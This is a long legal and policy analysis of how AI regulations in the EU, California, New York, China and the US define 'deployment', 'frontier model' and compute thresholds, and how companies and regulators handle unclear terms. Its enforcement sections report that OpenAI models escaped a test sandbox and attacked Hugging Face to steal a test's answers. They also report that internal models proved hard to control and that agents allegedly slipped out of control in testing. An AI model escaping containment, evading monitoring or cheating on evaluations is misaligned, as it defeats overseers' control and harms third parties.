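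Pistillo reads the exclusion for research and testing before a release as covering work on a model, not work that people do with it. On this reading, the exclusion ends when the company puts the resulting system into use, even internally. His memorandum leaves open which stages of development the exclusion covers, but the shorter summary, Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), includes both pre-training and the training that follows it.

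Under the current texts, the Act probably covers internal systems that staff use in the EU, and internal models that fit the Commission's example. The argument for systems rests on the Act's own definitions, while the argument for models depends on non-binding guidance and a recital, which can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it. A judge who gave "market" its ordinary meaning could reject the Commission's example.

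### Internal use in California and New York

California covers internal use by giving large frontier developers separate duties instead of widening the meaning of "deploy". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, sets out these duties. The developers' published safety frameworks must describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. They must review their assessments and safeguards before deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". They must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose.

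These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. The law requires a published report only when a third party gets access, but a member of the public who reads that California regulates internal deployment may expect one for internal use too. In the invented release, the laboratory might send the state its first summary in April for a model its staff had used since January.

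Smaller frontier developers do not have to send summaries, but they must still report critical safety incidents, whether or not they have deployed the model. Each report must state whether the incident involved internal use.

Kwon and Casper object that neither California nor New York defines "extensively". The word could refer to the number of users, the hours of use, how deeply the model is connected to other systems, or how much staff rely on its output. A company is probably not using a model extensively if forty researchers each ask it a few questions a week. It probably is if a single agent runs on the model day and night and can change the company's code, even though an auditor who counted users would find only one.

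The problem is limited because "extensively" applies only to the review that must come before the decision. The duties to send summaries and to explain how the company manages the risk refer simply to "internal use". A company could argue that its use had not become extensive and skip the review, but it could not use that argument to withhold the summary of an assessment it had already made.

Kwon and Casper identify two further gaps. The first is that internal models can change from week to week because no customer needs a stable version. A laboratory might assess a model in January, then fine-tune it daily and connect it to new tools throughout February. If it judged each change minor, it would have nothing new to disclose before its next summary, even if the model had become much more capable. The second is that many internal systems gradually move from experiment to daily use without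 any single decision that a lawyer could call deployment.

The remaining gap is that officials have few ways to learn about internal models. Customers, journalists and outside researchers can see a model once a company releases it, but not one used only inside the company. Under the federal bill, officials could request a developer's code, training data and weights, but they would first have to know that the bill covered that developer. New York requires large developers to register with the state, which identifies the companies but not the models they use internally. Both states receive summaries but have no independent way to check them.

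The study compares legal texts as they stood in January 2026 and does not document any company escaping oversight in these ways. Its account of the AI Act closely follows Pistillo's argument, so it adds little independent support on that point.

These rules matter more if companies stop releasing their best models. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, that these models had proved hard to contain or control in internal tests, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

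SB 53 does not require a public transparency report for a model that the company never makes available to outsiders. The EU Code requires a provider to assess a model throughout its development if the Act covers the model. The Act may not cover a model that the company never intends to release, unless its internal use is essential to a service or affects people's rights. A company that withholds a model because it seems too dangerous could therefore owe the public less information about it than about a safer model that it sells.

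### The "experimental" release of Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and labelled it "experimental". Developers and paying subscribers could use it at once, and free users followed within days. Google had not yet published a safety report. Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's product lead, told TechCrunch that the company had already tested the model for safety and would publish a model card, a document describing the model and its tests, when the model became generally available. Google published a short card on 16 April and a fuller one at the end of the month, both before the model became generally available in June.

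In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI that accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring its public commitments and that outside testers such as the UK AI Security Institute had run safety checks on its models, including Gemini 2.5.

The Seoul text partly supports both positions. Signatories promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to be publicly transparent about how they do so, with exceptions for sensitive information. The text does not define "deploy". Google's label was weak evidence that the model had not yet been deployed, since anyone with an account could use it for real work. But the text sets no deadline for publishing results, so the letter's signatories could more easily show that Google had departed from the spirit of the promise than identify when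 Google broke it.

California has since removed most of that room for argument. A developer must now publish its transparency report by the time it deploys the model, so a company in Google's position would need to publish by the first day. It could argue that it had opened the model mainly to collect feedback, which is a form of evaluation. That would be hard to sustain for a public chatbot, because people use it for their own work. If the argument succeeded, any developer could postpone its report by calling the release a test.

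In the EU, an "experimental" release can help the provider, because models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. If a provider first let Europeans use a model as an experiment in July 2025 and declared it generally available that September, the July date should count. The provider would then have a reason to tell the Commission that the model was out in July, even if it had told the public at the time that it was not.

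### What companies mean by deployment

The companies' own safety frameworks use the word in different ways, and the versions differ too.

The 2024 and 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy described the company's deployment standards as covering both external users and its own employees. This is close to how engineers use the term "deployment".

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally, and agents that it uses only internally if they substantially advance what AI can do. It also covers significant changes in the conditions of an existing deployment, such as releasing the weights. By this standard, the invented laboratory would need to reassess the risks for its September download, although SB 53 would not require a new public report.

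Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 required the company to approve a safety case before a model that had reached one of the framework's danger levels could enter "general availability". The rule allowed an experimental release before that approval. By Google's account, the rule did not apply to Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the model had reached none of the levels. The September 2025 version extended the safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models with advanced abilities in AI research.

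If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each given their engineers a new coding agent without telling anyone outside the company, they could have given different answers about whether they had deployed a new model. Anthropic's 2025 policy would have treated this as a deployment. OpenAI's framework would have covered it if the agent was a large enough advance, and Google DeepMind's would have covered it if the model had reached the relevant level and was used at large scale.

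A company's own definition of "deployment" can have legal effect. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their published frameworks, so a company that promises a review before any "deployment", and defines the word to include use by its own staff, has bound itself to more than the statute's definition would require. If the framework doesn't define the word, the company would probably argue for the statutory meaning, and an official could point to how its engineers use the word. A company can avoid the dispute by writing "external release" or "internal use" in each promise.

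### Deployment abroad in China's draft export list

In export law, whether a model counts as deployed can depend on the location of the computers running it. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reported that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

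Suppose a Chinese company runs a restricted model in Hangzhou and sells access to German customers through an interface. The draft does not treat this as a controlled export, but under the AI Act the company has placed the model on the EU market. If the company then copies the model to rented servers in Frankfurt to give them faster answers, it has deployed a restricted model abroad, so the Chinese controls would apply. Its status under the AI Act would not change.

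Unlike China's draft controls, the American order of June 2026 on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 restricted access by foreign nationals (Euronews, 2026), even if the weights never left the United States. The Chinese controls would not cover a German who queried a restricted Chinese model in Hangzhou, but the American order covered a German who queried Fable 5 on a server in Virginia.

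## What to do when a term stays unclear

A company can read every relevant text and still not know whether a rule covers its model. Suppose a developer counts 9.7 × 10^24 training operations for a model. It used another 5 × 10^23 to generate a first batch of private synthetic data, which it threw away before changing its method. If the batch is classed as a failed experiment, it stays out of the count and the model is below 10^25. If it is classed as part of selecting the best data, it counts, so the total is 1.02 × 10^25 and the presumption of systemic risk applies. The Commission's 2025 Guidelines support either reading, and the developer may have only two weeks to decide whether to notify the Commission.

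### From the text to a decision

These steps suit a company in that position and, with small changes, an official who has to apply the term.

1. *Read the definition in force and the provisions around it.* Check that nobody has amended it since.
2. *Read the guidance*, including its examples and footnotes.
3. *Read the history.* Earlier drafts and committee papers sometimes show which reading the drafters rejected.
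4. *Write down the reading you chose and the facts you assumed.*
5. *Ask the regulator.*
6. *Comply under protest, or contest the point.*
7. *Look again when the text or the model changes.*

Legislative history often helps less than people hope. The final SB 1047 set a floor of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning, and SB 53 has no equivalent. One lawyer could argue that legislators dropped the floor on purpose, so that even a little fine-tuning of a very large open-weight model makes a company a frontier developer. Another could argue that they never meant to cover such companies and saw no need for a floor. American judges who keep to the text may refuse to consider the history.

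The record should include the version of the text, the figures, the readings the company considered and the reason for its choice. The developer in Lyon would note why it abandoned the batch, who made that decision, and whether any of the data reached the model. An engineer can write this in an hour now but may be unable to reconstruct it in two years.

A company should assume that investigators will read the record. In August 2026, after OpenAI's models had attacked another company, several state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve records, including any internal concerns or recommendations about extra safeguards in testing, and warned of sanctions if it did not (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026).

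The record also has some legal value. The Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model only for an intentional or negligent breach, and a careful note made at the time is evidence against negligence, though not a complete defence. In *Schenker* (2013), a competition case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company could not escape a fine merely because its lawyer had advised that its conduct was legal.

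Regulators differ in how far they will answer questions. The Commission's AI Office encourages informal contact while a model is still in training, so the Lyon developer can ask about the discarded batch. The Bureau of Industry and Security has formal procedures for classifying items and giving advisory opinions on export rules. California's Attorney General gives formal opinions to public officials, not companies, so a developer unsure about SB 53 can write to the office but has no right to an answer.

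If a developer asks the regulator, the regulator learns about the problem and may give the stricter answer. The Lyon developer risks little by asking, because its next update will probably take the model past 10^25 operations even without the disputed batch. That would need only a little over 3 × 10^23 operations of further fine-tuning.

An official should follow the same steps more publicly. If the Commission decided that discarded first batches count, publishing that reading and applying it to later models would be fairer than announcing it in a decision against one company. An official should also check whether another law covers the same conduct in undisputed terms.

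### The cost of guessing wrong

The EU can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher limit once turnover exceeds €500 million. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and they apply only to large frontier developers.

| Yearly worldwide turnover | Highest EU fine | Highest SB 53 penalty for one violation |
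| --- | --- | --- |
| €100 million | €15 million | None, because the company is below $500 million |
| €2 billion | €60 million | $1 million |
| €50 billion | €1.5 billion | $1 million |

The EU maximum is the heavier burden for a small company, at 15 per cent of turnover in the first row. The Californian penalty for one violation is at most 0.2 per cent of revenue for any company large enough to owe it. SB 53 does not settle what counts as one violation, so a missing report might be a single violation or a new one each day.

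When a term stays unclear, a finance director may be tempted to weigh the cost of complying against the expected fine. Suppose a company with €2 billion in turnover would spend €3 million on the duties for models with systemic risk, but reads the law as not applying those duties to it. It estimates a 20 per cent chance that this reading is wrong, and guesses that the Commission would then fine it €6 million, a tenth of the maximum. The expected fine is €1.2 million, so ignoring the duties looks cheaper until the chance of being wrong reaches 50 per cent.

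The calculation leaves out most of what matters, including the Commission's power to order a provider to reduce a risk or recall the model. If the model earns €400 million a year in the EU, a month off the market costs about €33 million. The duties also exist because an evaluation may find a danger that would mostly harm people other than the provider.

Over-compliance also has drawbacks. A provider that accepts systemic-risk status takes on continuing evaluations, and its model goes on a list that the Commission publishes. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that an uncertain scope leads some companies to do more than the rule requires and others to break it by accident, while the public pays for more litigation and gets less protection.

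In general, a company should lean towards complying when a step is cheap and easy to reverse, such as sending a notification or publishing a short report, and save its objections for steps such as withdrawing a product. It should be more careful about promises, because promising in a published framework to test more than the law requires creates a duty in California. If the company does the extra testing without promising it, it pays only for the tests.

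### Contesting a classification under the AI Act

The AI Act has a procedure for complying under protest, but it covers only providers who think their model should stay out of the systemic-risk class even though it has crossed the threshold or will cross it. The European Commission describes the steps in its Guidelines.

The provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or the provider learning that it will. It may attach arguments that the model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof. The arguments must be substantiated enough to call the presumption "manifestly" into question, which is a high standard for a model that may not exist yet. The Commission therefore accepts forecast test scores as well as actual ones, and strongly advises providers to add details such as the architecture, the number of parameters and the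 training data.

A good argument that a model doesn't pose systemic risk compares it with the current leading models. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so scores far behind the leaders' would persuade it more if the model was trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations than with 9 × 10^25. An argument based on safeguards fails because the Commission considers that a model with filters and monitoring still poses systemic risk. In its view, the provider should present those measures as part of how it meets its duty to reduce the risk.

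The duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments. Suppose a provider estimates on 2 March that its compute will pass 10^25. It must notify the Commission by 16 March. The model passes the threshold on 20 May, and the Commission accepts the provider's arguments on 1 August. The provider has the full systemic-risk duties from 20 May to 1 August, because acceptance takes effect only when the Commission informs the provider. The Guidelines set no deadline for the decision, so that period could be much longer.

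If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it must first send the provider a draft decision, hear its views and give it access to the file. It must also give reasons for its final decision. Even after the Commission accepts the arguments, the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially, for example if the finished model performs much better than forecast, and the Commission can still designate the model under its separate power.

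A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give reasons that have arisen since the designation. If a provider should have notified the Commission and did not, the Commission can still designate the model, with duties that date back to the day the model qualified, and can fine the provider for failing to notify.

The developer in Lyon does not quite fit this procedure, because it disputes the count. Its best course is probably to notify, explain that it may be under the threshold, and argue that the model is in any case not among the most advanced. That protects it against a fine for failing to notify, but it also draws attention to the model.

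### Who decides what the words mean

Guidance shows a company how the regulator will act. The Commission says it will base enforcement on its Guidelines, and EU courts would hold it to that to some extent. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a cartel fines case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission risks breaching principles such as equal treatment if it departs from rules it has published. A provider that follows one of the Commission's examples closely is therefore fairly safe from enforcement by the Commission.

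A company that relies on the Commission's Guidelines has less protection against others than against the Commission. The Guidelines do not bind courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. They do not cover other EU laws, so a customer who sues over a faulty model can ignore them. The Commission can also amend or withdraw them.

Companies generally cannot sue over non-binding guidelines. A binding interpretation must come from a challenge to a decision, such as a designation or a fine, or from a national court that refers a question during another dispute. For example, a software firm's lawsuit against a laboratory over missing documentation might lead to the first ruling on what a general-purpose model is. Either route can take years, and a challenged decision stays in force meanwhile unless a court suspends it.

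In the United States, federal judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, because the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference in *Loper Bright* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, and under the older *Skidmore* standard, the agency's view counts only as far as it persuades them.

A dispute about electric motors shows the difference between a reasonable reading and the best one. A federal energy law defined "small electric motor", but the definition did not settle every case. In 2010 the Department of Energy issued a rule applying the term to motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. The manufacturers' trade association sued, arguing that motors between 1 and 3 horsepower were too powerful to count as small. In 2011 a federal court found that the statute could be read either way and upheld the department's reading as reasonable,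 without having to decide whose reading was better.

According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a court hearing the case today would have to ask that question. The department could still argue that Congress implicitly left the matter to it by telling it to set standards for these motors, but this argument would be weaker than the one that won in 2011. If the department's argument failed, the judge would compare the two definitions and choose the one more faithful to the statute.

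A compute threshold could be challenged in the same way. Suppose Congress passed a law covering any model that one could reasonably expect to match a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations, and an agency announced that in 2027 the threshold was 3 × 10^25. A company whose model was trained with 4 × 10^25 operations could sue. Under *Chevron* a reasonable number was enough, but now the agency would have to convince a judge that its number is right, unless Congress had expressly told it to set one. Justice Elena Kagan warned in her dissent that judges would end up deciding which rules constrain AI. *Legal Considerations* argues that she overstated the effect, but predicts that agencies will regulate more cautiously.

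Under *Skidmore*, a judge gives more weight to an agency's reading of a term if the agency reasoned it out thoroughly and has kept to it over time. An agency that wants a court to accept its number should therefore publish the engineering analysis behind it.

*Loper Bright* concerns statutes, and under *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) courts may still defer to an agency's reading of its own ambiguous regulation. If a court had ever considered the two notes numbered 2 in the 2025 export rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security might have been able to choose between them. Congress has also exempted export-control decisions from most of the ordinary law on challenging agencies, so an exporter in doubt has more reason to ask the bureau beforehand.

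*Loper Bright* is also limited to federal courts. California's judges already use their own judgement on state statutes and give an agency's view whatever weight the circumstances justify. No agency has power to define SB 53's terms, so if the Attorney General sued under it, the office's reading would be one side's argument.

### OpenAI's reading of its own framework

No company appears to have paid a penalty for misreading a term such as "frontier model", "training compute" or "deploy". The closest thing to a test case concerned a phrase that OpenAI itself wrote.

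OpenAI published GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company said it was treating the model as "High" for cybersecurity as a precaution, the first time it had given a model that rating. It had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of its cybersecurity tests. This led to the dispute, because a High rating brings further safeguards.

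OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out risks and required safeguards in a table. For High cybersecurity capability, one column requires safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment" against misalignment, meaning a model deceiving its developer or working against it. The neighbouring column lists the risks, including that a model could get around OpenAI's sandboxing or monitoring "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

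The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI broke SB 53 by releasing the model without those safeguards, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It held that the safeguards are necessary only when High cybersecurity capability occurs together with long-range autonomy, which it said this model had not shown. In the system card, OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in later versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

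The table's layout gives OpenAI an argument. The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", which suggests that each safeguard addresses a risk in the next column, and the risk that calls for misalignment safeguards is the one involving autonomy. The drafters may well have intended this.

The text supports the watchdog's reading, though. The safeguards column contains its own conditions, such as "for external deployment", and long-range autonomy isn't one of them. A separate row of the framework already calls for a misalignment report when a model with long-range autonomy is also High in any category. OpenAI's reading would make the cybersecurity entry mostly repeat that row, and lawyers usually prefer readings that give every provision some effect.

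Even on OpenAI's reading, the answer depended on the model's long-range autonomy. The company said it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes. The model solved none of the challenges in one outside test of multi-stage attacks, which supported OpenAI's view. But the system card itself says that results on simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw the model still making new findings after tens of hours.

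If the safeguards were mandatory, OpenAI would have had trouble showing that it met them. It monitored internal use only after the fact, and had said this would not be adequate for the kind of safeguards report its framework describes. The case therefore depended on whether the framework made the safeguards mandatory. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow the framework.

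An official would also have to establish which document SB 53 makes binding. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document, uses the statute's figures of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion. If the *Frontier Governance Framework* is OpenAI's statutory framework, breaking a promise in the *Preparedness Framework* would not automatically break the law.

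The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no finding has become public. OpenAI could have avoided most of the argument by amending the framework before the release. SB 53 lets a large developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, similarly called the law's demands low because a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed.

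### Enforcement after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, the site for sharing models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. This raised the question of whether they had reached "Critical", the level at which OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) reported that several experts thought they had, while Johnston noted that the wording left room for dispute.

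Under the framework, a model can reach that level in two ways. The first is to find and build working attacks on unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems, without human help. Johnston wondered whether the flaws used against Hugging Face were severe enough, and one victim is hardly "many" systems. The second is to devise and carry out a new attack strategy against hardened targets when given only a general goal. This route has no severity test, and the attack fits it better, though OpenAI could dispute whether the target was "hardened" or the strategy new. The company did not tell Nolan whether the models had met the standard, but promised a technical report. Its narrow reading from February had also become less useful, since these models had worked on their own for days.

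SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which cites Politico. Under the law, stolen weights or a loss of control over a model must be reported only if someone is hurt. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developers, except in tests designed to elicit deception. A sandbox escape arguably falls under that clause, since OpenAI was testing hacking skill, not escape. But exploiting a software flaw is not obviously deception.

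OpenAI itself disclosed the attack, and on 21 August it asked California to extend the law to models in training and evaluation. Fortune (2026) quoted an expert who said the request might also hinder OpenAI's competitors.

California then acted under other laws. Its Attorney General served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued the company on 16 November (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026). The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled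 on these allegations.

The complaint's first page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. Neither law depends on whether a model is "frontier", whether the company had "deployed" it or how much compute went into it. The unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, far below SB 53's maximum, but courts can count many violations in one course of conduct. The unfair competition law also lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes, so SB 53 could still come into the case. A company may therefore gain little by winning the argument over a technical definition.

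The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is also using a general law. On 2 October, Duball noted in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that reports of a widening FTC inquiry had appeared a day before California announced its subpoena. Later that month, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, October 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, October 2026) reported that the agency also wanted testimony from Anthropic's executives and had sent similar demands to people at other AI companies.

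The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and it judges deception by how a reasonable consumer would understand a statement. An engineer's own definition of "secure", "tested" or "open" is therefore a poor defence if ordinary customers would understand the word differently. The inquiry does not appear to have led to any charge or penalty so far.

In the EU, the AI Office has had its full powers over models since 2 August 2026. It describes its approach as "collaborative, staged, and proportionate", with informal cooperation during training and structured dialogue even after formal proceedings begin. For providers that have signed the Code of Practice, the Commission focuses on whether they follow it, and may reduce a fine for commitments they have carried out. Other providers have to explain how their own measures satisfy the Act and can expect more requests for information.

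The Commission does not appear to have announced a fine or a ruling on a contested classification in its first four months with these powers. Talks and requests for information are normally confidential, so the public record is weak evidence of how much the AI Office is doing. The Act also lets companies that build on a model file a complaint against its provider. A firm that never received documentation because the provider wrongly called its model open source would have a reason to complain and evidence to support the complaint.

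## Writing a definition that all three groups read the same way

Companies and officials can only choose between the readings that a drafter left open, so a dispute over a word is easiest to settle before anyone has to apply it. The practices below suit a statute, an agency rule or a company's safety framework, and are listed in the order a drafter needs them.

### Purpose, responsible party and trigger

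The rule's purpose comes first because it determines what kind of test the definition needs. Bommasani and colleagues advised California to be clear about what a rule should achieve before choosing a threshold. If the aim is to examine abilities that nobody has seen before, a model can fall outside the definition once regulators understand it.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* cites the US Toxic Substances Control Act as a precedent. The act requires clearance before a company manufactures a "new chemical substance". The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies have made in the United States, and any substance not on it counts as new. An AI law could use a register of examined models in the same way, though someone would have to decide when officials knew enough about a model to add it. Like a relative test, a register would not suit a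 rule meant to stop dangerous abilities from spreading.

California's vetoed SB 1047 included its purpose in the rule for updating its definition of a covered model. According to *SB 1047* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the June version, a new state division could update the definition, but each update had to make it apply to the models "that pose the greatest risk of enabling critical harms". An engineer proposing a new number and a judge reviewing it would both have had that standard to work from.

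A rule also needs a responsible party and an event that starts the duty, preferably in the same sentence. Article 2 of the EU AI Act has both. In the amended text that Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, the Act applies to "providers" who are "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union". This makes the party, the product and the place clear. The remaining dispute is over internal use, which "placing on the market" describes poorly, so drafters should test a verb against difficult cases before choosing it.

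The June version of SB 1047 required that, before "using" a covered model, a developer assess whether it could cause critical harm. An engineer would have found this impossible to obey literally, because nobody can properly assess a model without running it. The final bill exempted use for training and reasonable evaluation.

The same version dealt with modified models more completely than SB 53. Whoever used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model became the developer of a new one. Below that figure, the original developer stayed responsible for the fine-tuned copy. Under SB 53, two companies can arguably produce a frontier model together without either being a frontier developer.

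However, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that an original developer could guarantee the safety of copies that others had changed so much. It cited leaked and possibly unreliable figures suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, and OpenAI's statement that 50 to 100 examples are enough to start changing a model's behaviour. Those examples come to roughly 200,000 tokens, or one 65-millionth of the original training data. The rule made a developer responsible for every fine-tuned copy, but it could hold the original developer responsible for changes it had no way to foresee.

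### Units and counting rules

California's bills state the unit correctly. SB 1047 used "integer or floating-point operations" for the total used in training, and "integer or floating-point operations per second" for the speed of a computing cluster. A drafter who relies on abbreviations risks repeating WilmerHale's mistake of describing the EU's total as a speed. The committee's analysis also writes 10^26 with a caret. A superscript can disappear when someone copies the text, which would change the threshold to 1026 operations.

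The final SB 1047 had a careful rule for calculating training cost. A covered model's training had to cost more than $100 million, "calculated using the average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training" and "as reasonably assessed by the developer". This specified which prices to use, on what date, and who does the calculation, so a company that owned its data centre could not escape the law by reporting only its electricity bill. The quoted definition has no equivalent rule for counting operations, although the previous sections showed that two careful people can get counts that differ by a factor of ten.

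Short clarifications help too. In two footnotes to its 2025 Guidelines, the European Commission explains that "text" includes code and "audio" includes speech. Without them, a company selling a model trained only to write software could have argued that the model did not generate text.

### Bright lines, presumptions and the drafts of SB 1047

Everyone who applies a bright-line numerical threshold gets the same answer, while a presumption can be disputed and a capability test can't be run until the model exists. The drafts of SB 1047 show the effect of combining several tests.

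The May 2024 version had a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations and an alternative test based on how a model compared with a 2024 model of that size on common benchmarks.

An engineer would have noticed that the law would have compared future models with a 2024 model that, as far as outsiders knew, nobody had built. According to *Legal Considerations*, developers had trained the most capable models of that time with 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer. A developer would have had to extrapolate from these smaller models to find out what its own model was being compared with. Naming a set of tests and a score on each would have been clearer, though companies could then have trained their models to fall short of those scores.

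By June the capability test had gone, and a model had to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs. The final version added a floor of $10 million for fine-tuning. Four invented models show the effect:

| Model | May 2024 | June 2024 | Final |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 × 10^26 operations, costing $150 million | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| 6 × 10^25 operations, costing $60 million, as able as the 2024 yardstick | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
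| 2 × 10^26 operations, costing $70 million after prices fall | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| A covered model that another company fine-tunes with 4 × 10^25 operations, costing $8 million | Covered, if the original training counts | Covered as a new model | Not a new covered model |

The May version's "or" widened the class, and the later "and" narrowed it. When the bill was under debate, the cost floor excluded no models, because training with more than 10^26 operations already cost more than $100 million. But if 10^26 operations cost $100 million in 2024 and that price halved every two years, a developer in 2030 could use almost 8 × 10^26 operations without being covered by the law.

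The $100 million floor also weakened officials' power to update the definition. From 2027 they could have changed the compute threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the floor. Suppose officials found in 2028 that models trained with 2 × 10^25 operations could cause mass casualties, and lowered the threshold to match. If such a model cost $10 million to train, the law still would not have covered it.

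The committee knew this and wrote that the floor might need legislative action later, but it also presented the fixed floor as a reassurance to start-ups, since no official could extend the bill to cheap models. That was a reasonable promise. But if the aim was to catch dangerous models, it was a mistake to let officials change only one of two linked numbers. The AI Act's design seems better for that aim, because its capability test also applies below the compute threshold.

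Drafters also have to decide how to treat a value exactly at a threshold. In the committee's summary of the June version, fine-tuning with a quantity "equal to or greater than" 3 × 10^25 operations created a new covered model, while fine-tuning with a quantity "not exceeding" that figure produced a copy for which the original developer was responsible. A run of exactly 3 × 10^25 operations fit both descriptions. A company is unlikely to hit that figure by accident, but it might do so deliberately.

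### Examples on both sides of the line

Examples help most where readers are likely to disagree. The European Commission's Guidelines give one example of a general-purpose model and nine of models that are not. The best of the nine is a model trained to make sound effects. It can produce speech, but the speech doesn't stay coherent over a short conversation, which gives readers some idea of how competent the Commission expects a general-purpose model to be.

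Only one of the nine examples is in scope, though, and it is an ordinary language model that clearly qualifies. Under the Guidelines, a model trained with fewer than 10^23 operations may exceptionally be general-purpose, and a model that makes images from text may qualify, but the list has no example of either. A developer with a small but unusually able model can learn from the examples what would keep it out of scope, but not what would bring it in.

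An example should also come with its reason. The Commission counts discarded synthetic samples because the developer needed them to find the good ones, and a reader can apply that reason to samples that a person sorted. The related exclusion for failed experiments has no worked example, so the developer in the previous section couldn't tell whether its discarded first batch counted. An example of a batch that narrowly qualifies for the exclusion would probably have settled the question.

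### Who may change the definition

A fixed numerical threshold can become outdated, as happened with American export controls on supercomputers. In the 1990s the rules defined a supercomputer by its speed, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Ordinary commercial computers soon reached the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly to avoid harming American manufacturers. Eventually MTOPS became obsolete as a measure, and *Legal Considerations* describes several years in which the controls were "ineffective at best".

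Raising the threshold dealt with faster machines but not with a metric that no longer tracked what officials cared about. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend a power to replace the metric as well as adjust its value. The final SB 1047 would have let officials change only the number of operations. If long reasoning during use comes to matter more than training, an agency that can change only that number could keep adjusting it without measuring the right thing.

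| Route | What it can change | What stands in the way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delegated act under the AI Act | The Act's thresholds; it can also add benchmarks and indicators | Parliament or the Council can object within three months, or six if either extends the period |
| Revision of the Commission's Guidelines | The Commission's own readings, such as the 10^23 criterion | Nothing formal, but the Guidelines cannot alter the Act |
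| US agency rule | Whatever the statute allows | Public comment, White House review and lawsuits |
| SB 53 | Nothing directly; a department recommends | The legislature has to pass a bill |
| New EU legislation | Anything | Parliament and the Council have to agree |

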